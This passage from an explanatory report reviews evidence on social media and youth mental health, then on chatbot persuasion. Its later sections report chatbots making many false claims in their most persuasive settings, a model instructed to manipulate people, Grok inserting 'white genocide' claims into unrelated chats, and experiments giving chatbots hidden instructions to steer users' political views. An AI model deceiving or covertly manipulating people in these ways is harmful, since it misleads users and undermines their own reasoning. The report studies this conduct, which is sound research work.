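Small trials may exaggerate the benefit, because participants know what they have given up and because journals are more likely to publish positive results. The true effects may also differ, since many of these trials restricted social media in general, while the Meta experiment removed one platform.

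The length of the break may matter too. Ferguson's 2024 review of 27 experiments found an average effect not significantly different from zero. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed the review in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* because it had ignored how long the breaks lasted. *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*, on the blog Shores of Academia, splits Ferguson's figures by length of break and reports effects of −0.18 SD for one day, +0.02 for a week and +0.20 for several weeks. The 2026 review also found that longer breaks reduced depression more, but Burnell and colleagues found no consistent pattern.

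### Haidt and his critics

Haidt argues that social media was a substantial cause of the decline in teenage mental health that began in many Western countries in the early 2010s. Critics, including the psychologists Candice Odgers and Amy Orben, think the evidence is too weak for that conclusion. According to *Mountains of Evidence*, a post in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, most researchers accept that social media use is correlated with anxiety and depression and that cutting down has some benefit. They disagree about whether the effects are large enough to matter.

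Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough*, separate the question of whether social media is safe for adolescents today from the question of whether it caused the earlier decline in their mental health. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* (2026) observes that the two sides of the debate have been arguing about different things, one about safety and the other about measurable effects on a population.

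Some of the safety evidence concerns specific harms rather than depression scores. In an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported receiving unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Haidt and Rausch say they know of no researcher who denies that millions of adolescents a year suffer harms of this kind. An experiment that measures average mood could easily miss these harms.

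Haidt and Rausch also rely on what young people say about themselves. In a poll of Americans aged 18 to 27, 47% wished TikTok had never existed and 34% said the same of Instagram, but only 15% said so of YouTube. In another survey, 34% of teenage girls said social media made them feel worse about their lives, while 74% of teenagers said it made them feel more connected to their friends' lives. Haidt and Rausch consider such benefits irrelevant to whether social media is safe, as they would be for alcohol, but the benefits do affect whether a ban would do more good than harm. People can also misjudge the causes of their own unhappiness, especially after years of hearing that phones are to blame.

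Researchers also disagree about the correlations. In a 2019 analysis of three large surveys, Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being. Haidt and Rausch focus on heavy social media use, where the differences are larger. In Western Europe, girls who use social media for more than seven hours a day rate their lives almost a full point lower, out of 10, than girls who use it for less than one hour, according to the World Happiness Report. But unhappiness may also lead girls to use social media more. When Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues applied standard correlational methods to their Facebook and Instagram data, the results differed from their experimental results in unpredictable directions.

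There is little experimental evidence on how restricting social media affects children under 16. ScienceBlog's *Governments Are Banning Teens from Social Media Without Any Evidence* describes a 2026 review by Monika Neff Lind, Stephen Schueller and Odgers of 40 randomised experiments on such restrictions. None included anyone under 16. The restrictions lasted 16 days on average, and eight of the experiments found that people felt worse. Testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee cites a 2024 trial by Schmidt-Persson and colleagues that did include children. Those who cut their screen time for two weeks had fewer emotional and behavioural difficulties, but the trial covered screens of all kinds, not just social media.

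Experiments in which individual adults stop using social media for two weeks cannot show how a child is affected by growing up among classmates who are all on Instagram. The small effects found in these experiments are therefore not proof that social media is safe, or that it caused a generation's decline in mental health.

The historical evidence is mixed. Haidt and Rausch note that the life satisfaction of 15-year-olds fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018, and that loneliness at school rose in 34 of 35 countries between 2012 and 2018. A common cause such as the smartphone would fit that pattern. But the World Happiness Report finds that in regions with about 90% of the world's population, young people now rate their lives higher than in 2006–2010, either in absolute terms or relative to older adults. Latin America combines heavy social media use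 with high youth well-being. Among girls in the UK and Ireland, the gap in life satisfaction between those who feel they belong at school and those who don't is four times the gap between light and heavy users of social media.

Finally, they disagree about what to do under uncertainty. Haidt and Rausch ask readers to decide which side is probably right, the standard in a civil trial. They argue that making children wait until 16 would do little harm, while leaving them exposed could do a great deal. Lind and colleagues reply that bans have drawbacks too. Teenagers may open fake adult accounts without parental controls or move to sites with less moderation, and age checks raise privacy concerns.

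The World Happiness Report concludes that heavy social media use is an important part of the explanation for falling youth well-being in English-speaking countries and Western Europe, but not all of it. There is strong evidence that many teenagers encounter serious harm on these platforms. Social media plausibly drove the decline in some countries, but the size of its effect remains very uncertain. Expert reviews don't settle the question. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, who contributed a chapter to the report, compared three prominent reviews and found that they shared less than 1% of their sources.

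### The collective trap

Many people who wish TikTok did not exist use it every day. Weak self-control is one possible reason. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested another possible reason, a collective trap, in which people use a product because others do, although many would prefer that nobody used it.

In the summer of 2023, the researchers asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up a platform for four weeks. The main results come from 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. A computer set an offer of real money, and a selected student whose minimum price was below it would receive the full offer, so students had no reason to overstate their price.

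| Who deactivates | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Want to receive $55 | Want to receive $47 |
| The student, after the researchers have asked all other participants on campus to deactivate | Want to receive $39 | Want to receive $37 |
| All participants on campus, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The usual economic measure of a product's value is the first row, which suggests that TikTok benefits its users by $55 each. That measure assumes that other people keep using it. If a world without TikTok has a value of zero, the averages imply:

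value of using TikTok while others use it = −$24

value of staying off while others use it = −$24 − $55 = −$79

A student who would be $24 worse off using the app and $79 worse off without it will use it. The $55 "benefit" comes from avoiding a loss that exists only because everyone else uses the app. The estimates of $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year could overstate what users gain for the same reason, if they take other people's use as given.

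Only some users are in the trap. About 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave. TikTok also makes non-users worse off. A later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports that the average amount people would pay for a campus without TikTok rises from $24 to $43 when non-users are included, so non-users must be willing to pay more than users.

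This is the clearest case in the research on feeds of a harm that individual choice cannot correct. The students already know what they would prefer, and even a rational student with strong self-control would be stuck. A time limit helps someone who scrolls for longer than they meant to, but not someone whose friends make all their plans on Instagram. These students need a change that reaches many people at once, such as a joint agreement to leave or a rule for everyone.

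To check that students weren't just expressing dislike of technology companies, the researchers ran the same experiment on navigation apps. Users placed a large positive value on the apps' existence. But there are other reasons for caution. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused may value the platforms more, but 39% of the Instagram users who refused still said they would prefer a world without Instagram. Also, the campus-wide deactivation would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of a university's students. Participants in the Instagram study gave this a 45% chance on average, and those who thought it more likely had a stronger preference for everyone to leave.

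The middle row of the table is harder to explain. Students wanted $39 to leave TikTok after most others had supposedly left, yet they would pay to have the whole campus leave, themselves included. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that people value exclusivity. Students may also have answered differently when they were choosing for a whole campus.

The most common reason students gave for staying was fear of missing out. If they overestimate what they would miss, they could discover this by leaving, and individual choice would correct more of the harm than the figures imply. But the World Happiness Report notes that after a month without Facebook had made people happier, they still wanted to be paid a significant sum to stay away for another month.

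Even a network with a chronological feed could create this trap by leaving people out. But the trap lets companies increase demand without improving their product, by making life worse for non-users. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore recommend regulating features that penalise non-users, and also discuss taxes and voluntary schemes for users to leave together.

### Courts, regulators and Australia's age limit

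Thousands of American lawsuits allege that platforms are deliberately designed to be addictive. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. A judge later refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies appealed in July, as BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) report. A New Mexico jury has also found against Meta in a case about the safety of children on its platforms. Companies have settled claims by school districts without a ruling on whether the claims were true.

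In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act. It criticised features including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender. TikTok can respond before any final decision.

A verdict like the one in Los Angeles shows that a jury thought a product's design probably harmed one person. The trial can also reveal what the company knew, which experiments on users can't. But a verdict doesn't show how common the harm is. Suppose a platform seriously harms 1,000 of its million users, helps another 1,000 equally, and doesn't affect the rest. Each person harmed might win in court, although the average effect is zero. If the platform instead made all million users 0.05 SD more depressed, perhaps none of them could prove their case, but the population would be worse off. Plaintiffs' lawyers also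 choose which cases to bring, so plaintiffs are not a representative sample of users.

Since December 2025, Australia has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Researchers at the University of Newcastle surveyed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the rule began and three months after. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Between 15% and 19% of the adolescents used a fake account. Daily use fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15 and did not change among those aged 12 and 13.

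A second study found a clearer effect on account ownership. Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that the share of children with an account fell from 52% to 42%, although about eight in ten were still using social media. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) adds that their use of AI chatbots did not change significantly, so there is no sign yet that they moved to chatbots instead.

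These figures measure how well the law is enforced, and the Newcastle researchers say its full effects may take years to appear. The figures are also a poor test of whether an age limit can end a collective trap, because most children have not left the platforms. A 14-year-old who obeys the rule while most classmates ignore it is in much the same position as a student who gives up TikTok alone.

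## How strongly conversation with an AI changes minds

Persuasive chatbots are meant to change minds, while feeds may do so as a by-product of holding attention. A chat of about ten minutes typically shifts opinions more than political advertising does, though most of the shift disappears within months. Whether this persuasion is harmful depends partly on how the chatbot does it.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

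Persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing minds or behaviour through communication, which includes both a good lecture and a confidence trick. Some writers reserve the word for appeals to reason, but Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, prefer the broad sense because an AI instructed to change opinions is likely to mix rational and manipulative strategies.

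The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) divides persuasion, broadly defined, into rational persuasion and manipulation. A rational persuader is open about their goal, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves people free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses people's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion is not persuasion, because it works by restricting someone's options.

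Suppose an airline's chatbot sells travel insurance. It persuades customers rationally if it explains what the policy covers and what it costs. It manipulates them if it shows a countdown to make them panic, and deceives them if it makes up a story about a passenger who declined the policy and lost thousands. It coerces them if it refuses to issue a ticket unless they buy the policy.

True statements can also mislead. A chatbot arguing for a new airport might give twelve facts in favour and none against. Users who know that it is an advocate can allow for that. But *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that even a true statement is deceptive if the sender intends it to create a belief that the sender thinks is false. If the operator chose a figure from the only year in which noise complaints fell, so that residents would think the airport was quiet, the chatbot would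 be deceiving them.

Flattery is manipulation when it takes the place of a reason. Telling someone that they are too intelligent to oppose an airport gives them no reason to support it, even if the compliment is sincere. Conceding a good point they have made may please them just as much, but it is relevant to the question and helps them think about it.

A chatbot with an undisclosed sponsor is harder to classify. Akbulut and colleagues require rational persuasion to have open goals, so a chatbot secretly funded by the airport's builders would not qualify, even if all its arguments were sound. Under a definition quoted in *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), manipulation must be covert and must exploit a weakness in someone's decision-making. Hiding the sponsor is certainly covert, and it arguably exploits a weakness too, because people can't consider the source when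 deciding how far to trust the message.

A health chatbot that knowingly exaggerates the death rate from measles is deceiving a parent, even if the parent has their child vaccinated as a result. If nobody knew that the figure was wrong, the chatbot made an error and did not deceive anyone. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. In the deceptive case, the process damages the parent's ability to reason from true information, but the outcome is not harmful. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act would probably not cover this case, because it bans manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Conversely, rational persuasion can respect someone's autonomy and still lead to harm, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes.

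Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on manipulation in public policy, finance and health, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. In some conversations the model was told to use manipulative techniques, and in others it had a hidden goal but was not told to manipulate. A comparison group read information cards. The model could manipulate when instructed to, and it changed beliefs and behaviour. But how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. Counting these techniques in a transcript is therefore a poor measure of influence, and a large change of opinion is not evidence of manipulation.

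### Candidates, policies and campaign advertisements

Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI that argued for one of the candidates, and then rated their preference again (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*). They knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. The average effect across all participants was 2 to 3 points.

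Effects were larger in other votes. In experiments with about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles before their 2025 elections, chatbots moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points. Among 501 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift was 10 to 23 points, depending on their initial views. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump that further information made little difference.

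These points measure movement along a scale, not changed votes. David Rand, a senior author of the study, said about one in 25 respondents in the United States and one in ten in Canada and Poland reported changing their voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

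The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. It collected 76,977 responses from British adults, who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models for an average of nine minutes. The study varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the user, and measured participants' agreement on a scale from 0 to 100.

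| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message by the same model | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| Selecting replies with a second model that predicts persuasiveness | 2.3 for open models, 0.6 for leading commercial ones |
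| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Personalising the argument | 0.4 |

At each turn, the researchers had the chatbot draft at least twelve replies and used the one that the second model rated most persuasive. This made Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. People can train and run small open models without the largest companies, so those companies' safeguards can't contain persuasive AI on their own. When the researchers combined the most effective settings, they estimated an average shift of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed.

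Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. Their two experiments involved 19,145 Americans. In the first, chatbots produced a 20.3-percentage-point rise in the share of people who favoured letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds produced a 13.5-point rise. On the minimum wage, chatbots produced a 13.6-point rise. The video on that issue failed to display, so the comparison figure of 5.9 points comes from an earlier experiment. Anthropic's Claude models were generally the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

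The chatbots had an advantage in time as well as technique. A typical conversation lasted seven turns and included more than 600 words from the AI, so the experiment compares two ways of campaigning without holding the amount of argument equal. How useful the result is to a campaign also depends on whether voters who would watch a short video would agree to a conversation.

### Against champion debaters and professional canvassers

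Talking to anyone for ten minutes might change a mind, so it is useful to compare AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinions, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

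| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had three weeks' notice, helped choose the issues, and were paid for research, with bonuses for success. For the coaching, they used a tool that let them argue with the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. No individual human persuader's estimated effect exceeded the AI's. Among people who had initially opposed the assigned position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

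The contest favoured the AI in some ways, because everyone had to type, nobody could paste in a prepared answer, and the persuaders were strangers to the people they addressed. A canvasser on a doorstep or a trusted friend might do better. The result is still strong for text conversation, because it held across all ten issues and against several kinds of skilled opponent.

### Many claims, delivered quickly

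The AI's main advantage seems to be the amount of information it can produce. Debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI models wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write about 55 words, those models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

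The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. On a 100-point scale, participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, and their ratings of how well it understood them fell by 7. Across human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups.

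Earlier experiments support the same conclusion. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots were more persuasive when told to use facts and evidence than when given any of seven other instructions, including to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots not to use facts, and these persuaded people less. A referee objected that the instructions also banned rationality and critical thinking, so the chatbots may have done worse because their ability to argue was restricted more generally.

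Making more claims might be more persuasive because each claim adds a little weight, because a longer list is more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person, or because people take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The last explanation is closer to manipulation, because it relies on a mental shortcut that works whether or not the claims are good. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

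The number of claims also can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' average from roughly 3 claims per conversation to 4.6 without significantly improving their results. The slowed-down AI made about 12 claims, so it should have beaten the debaters if only the count mattered, but it tied with them. The time and length limits also changed several things at once, so they are better evidence that fast, long replies matter than that facts do.

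Chen and colleagues provide further evidence against a simple version of the theory. They used the same fact-based instructions as the 2025 study and found that these did not make the models more persuasive overall. The instructions made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0, so telling a model to give more evidence appears to help only some models. In their analysis of 4,790 conversations, suggestions for action, such as calling a state representative, were associated with larger changes of opinion, but explicit sources and numbers were not. This may be because chatbots suggest action only to people who already seem convinced.

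### Why the most persuasive settings made more false claims

In the 2025 British experiments, an AI fact-checker rated 81% of the chatbots' claims accurate. Its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. Accuracy fell in the most persuasive settings. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. The instruction to use facts therefore produced about twice as many true claims, but more than four times as many false ones. The combination of settings designed for maximum persuasion produced roughly seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average condition.

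In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, Rand argues that chatbots make false claims because they eventually run out of accurate evidence for their side and start "grasping at straws". On this view, the false claims result from making so many claims and are not what persuades people. One experiment supports this, as a model told to fabricate information made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

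In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The proportion of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether the listener thought they had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). An operator who cares only about persuading people therefore has little reason to check facts, and listeners can't be relied on to catch false claims during the conversation.

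Lin and colleagues also found that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told the chatbots to stick to facts. But the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy is not fixed. Training a model to imitate successful conversations made it more accurate without changing how persuasive it was. In the 2026 study, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate.

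### Why personalisation added little

Personalising AI's messages had little or no clear effect on their persuasiveness in three studies, although many people fear that AI will study each voter and find the argument that works on them. Hackenburg and colleagues tested several methods of personalisation in 2025. They gave models the user's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained some on data that also included age, gender, ideology and party. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1. In Poland, Lin and colleagues greatly reduced personalisation and found no significant loss of persuasion. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

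Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, reported more success. In one experiment, participants rated political messages that matched their ideology as more persuasive, and were willing to donate slightly more to the politicians who used them. However, people can rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds, and they may simply prefer messages they already agree with.

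Personalisation can help only if people respond differently to the same argument. If the best argument for a new railway is the best one for almost everybody, knowing a voter's age and party adds little. Even without personal data, a model responds to the user's objections during a conversation, which may already provide much of the benefit of personalisation. A small gain from personalisation could still matter in a close election, but these results suggest that a campaign gains more power from controlling how a model is trained and instructed than from having a file on each voter.

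### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion may not lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to support causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants could sign a real petition with their name and email address. The persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral conversation.

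The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the two effects were almost uncorrelated across the 15 combinations of model and instructions. In the second, fact-based instructions were among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the least effective for signing, which they raised by 16.2 points. Signing rose by 23.7 points with a mixture of all the strategies, which included asking people to plan when and how they would act and leading them from small commitments to larger ones. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who already had. A campaign could therefore use a chatbot to mobilise its supporters even if the chatbot converted few opponents.

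In the last of the 2026 experiments against human experts, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The experts were canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence. This time the AI's instructions emphasised facts about what a donation would achieve.

Signing a petition and giving away part of a small bonus are minor commitments, so they don't show whether a chatbot could persuade someone to vote for a different party, get vaccinated or make a large donation. The researchers also paid participants, as is usual in such experiments.

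### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested the idea that earlier attempts to debunk conspiracy theories had failed because the evidence was too general. They had people discuss a theory they believed with a chatbot that responded to their particular reasons for believing it. According to the Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the study involved 2,190 Americans, and belief fell by 20% on average, equivalent to a drop from 80 to 64 on a 100-point confidence scale. The reduction lasted for at least two months, and 99% of a sample of the chatbot's claims were true.

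Later experiments extended the method to other beliefs. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested it on conspiracy theories about the attempted assassination of Trump in July 2024, about a week after the shooting, when much less evidence was available. The ADL, an organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published a study of 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. The conversation substantially reduced their belief and improved attitudes towards Jews among those who had started with unfavourable views.

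These results count against the idea that people reject any fact that threatens their identity. They also show that a chatbot can be both highly accurate and strongly persuasive when the evidence is mostly on one side. But *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that chatbots arguing against conspiracy theories were not consistently more persuasive than chatbots arguing for them. A follow-up conversation correcting the conspiracy claims reversed the new beliefs, and instructions to use only accurate information made the chatbot much less able to create them. Whoever writes a chatbot's instructions therefore has much influence over whether these conversations leave people better informed.

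Chatbots can also inform people when persuasion is not the aim. In a British experiment, people who researched political topics with a chatbot learned as much as those who searched the web (Luettgau et al., 2025, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*).

### How long the effects last

In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month. In the American election experiment, about a third remained after 41 days. A conversation a few weeks before polling day could therefore still influence a voter, though much less than the effect measured immediately afterwards would suggest.

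The longest follow-up was in the contest with human experts, where 2,782 participants rated their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

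Some of the effect lasted for months, so people were probably not just telling researchers what they wanted to hear. But about 85% of the effect had faded by then, along with most of the AI's lead over human experts. In ordinary life, a chatbot's lasting influence may depend more on how often people return to it than on how persuasive one conversation is.

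## From persuasive conversations to effects on a population

In almost all the experiments on persuasive chatbots, researchers paid people to discuss a political topic. Outside a study, somebody has to get that conversation started. Many political scientists follow John Zaller, whose 1992 book on public opinion divides persuasion into two steps: a person must receive a message and then accept it. For a whole population, this means:

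average effect = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

In a survey experiment, nearly everyone assigned to the chatbot talks to it, so the experiment measures only how much a conversation persuades the people who have it. The effect on a population also depends on how many people have such conversations and how far the other side's efforts offset them.

### A hidden instruction in an everyday chatbot

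In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company might also steer its users less obviously. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well this would work. They built a chatbot app with web search and voice features and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the app, and could import their preferences from the chatbot they already had.

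The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

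| Outcome (95% confidence interval) | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Views on basic income | 0.034 SD (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 SD (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Support for paying every adult $1,500 a month, counted as a vote | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The average of 0.034 SD is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes people who never encountered the argument. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected nobody else, dividing the average effect by that share gives an effect of 0.068 SD on the people reached (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.136). Put back into the formula, and allowing for rounding:

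0.51 × 0.068 SD ≈ 0.035 SD

Limited reach explains only part of the gap between hidden and open persuasion. If everyone reached had moved by 0.36 SD, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD. The actual effect was about a fifth of that, so the hidden arguments were also much less persuasive to those who received them. They were short, with the sentences that mentioned basic income typically totalling 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

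Timing exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many people in the hidden-persuasion group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. Among those whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on people reached was 0.14 SD, only two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. This group was not random, so the estimate is only suggestive. The researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the hidden effect was so small. It is therefore unknown how much of the open conversation's 0.36 SD effect would have lasted.

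Repeated persuasion did not seem to have a larger effect. The third of users whose earlier conversations suggested the most opportunities for persuasion had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. Weekly surveys also showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time. This is some evidence against the fear that the effects of small nudges accumulate, although about two brief arguments in eight weeks are a weak test.

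### Few openings, and some suspicion

Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because it relates to jobs, money and automation, which people often discuss with chatbots. But the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and after five weeks a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to the app's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on its home screen, and the share rose to 60% by the end. This exceeds 51% because some mentions did not argue the assigned side. Most other political subjects would have given the chatbot fewer chances to raise them. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, compared with 0.7% for the war in Iran, 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

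On five-point scales, people in the hidden-persuasion group agreed slightly more than those with the ordinary chatbot that their chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 points). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company that pushed harder would be easier to catch and would lose customers. Their data only weakly support the claim about losing customers. The hidden-persuasion group trusted the chatbot as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, though the researchers were paying everyone to have at least ten conversations a week.

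The experiment may overstate or understate what a company could do. It covered one issue, on which few people have firm opinions, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a major election. Their payments and the added features probably created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would. But they deliberately kept the instruction restrained and did not train the models to be more persuasive. Participants had used the chatbot for only a month, and they knew the study might expose them to persuasive information.

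An earlier test on the same app suggests that hidden persuasion works better when users are already discussing the subject. The researchers paid people to talk to the chatbot about social media. For a randomly chosen half, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the rest got a balanced account. The hidden instruction moved views by 0.17 SD (95% confidence interval 0.095 to 0.240), five times the effect of the main experiment. The effect was 0.10 SD after three weeks and no longer detectable after nine. The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance, but it suggests that the danger depends heavily on how often people bring up politics themselves.

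### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

The best public data on how often people discuss politics with chatbots come from Anthropic, which makes Claude. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week in September. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

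These shares rose sharply as the vote approached. On Election Day, about 10% of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The share about elections was about ten times that in September. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood on an issue.

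Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* found a similar pattern in Anthropic's data for April and May. Politics made up roughly half a percent of American conversations, about as much as home furnishing, and only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In eight states that held primary elections in May, the political share rose by about 20% relative to 22 states that voted later.

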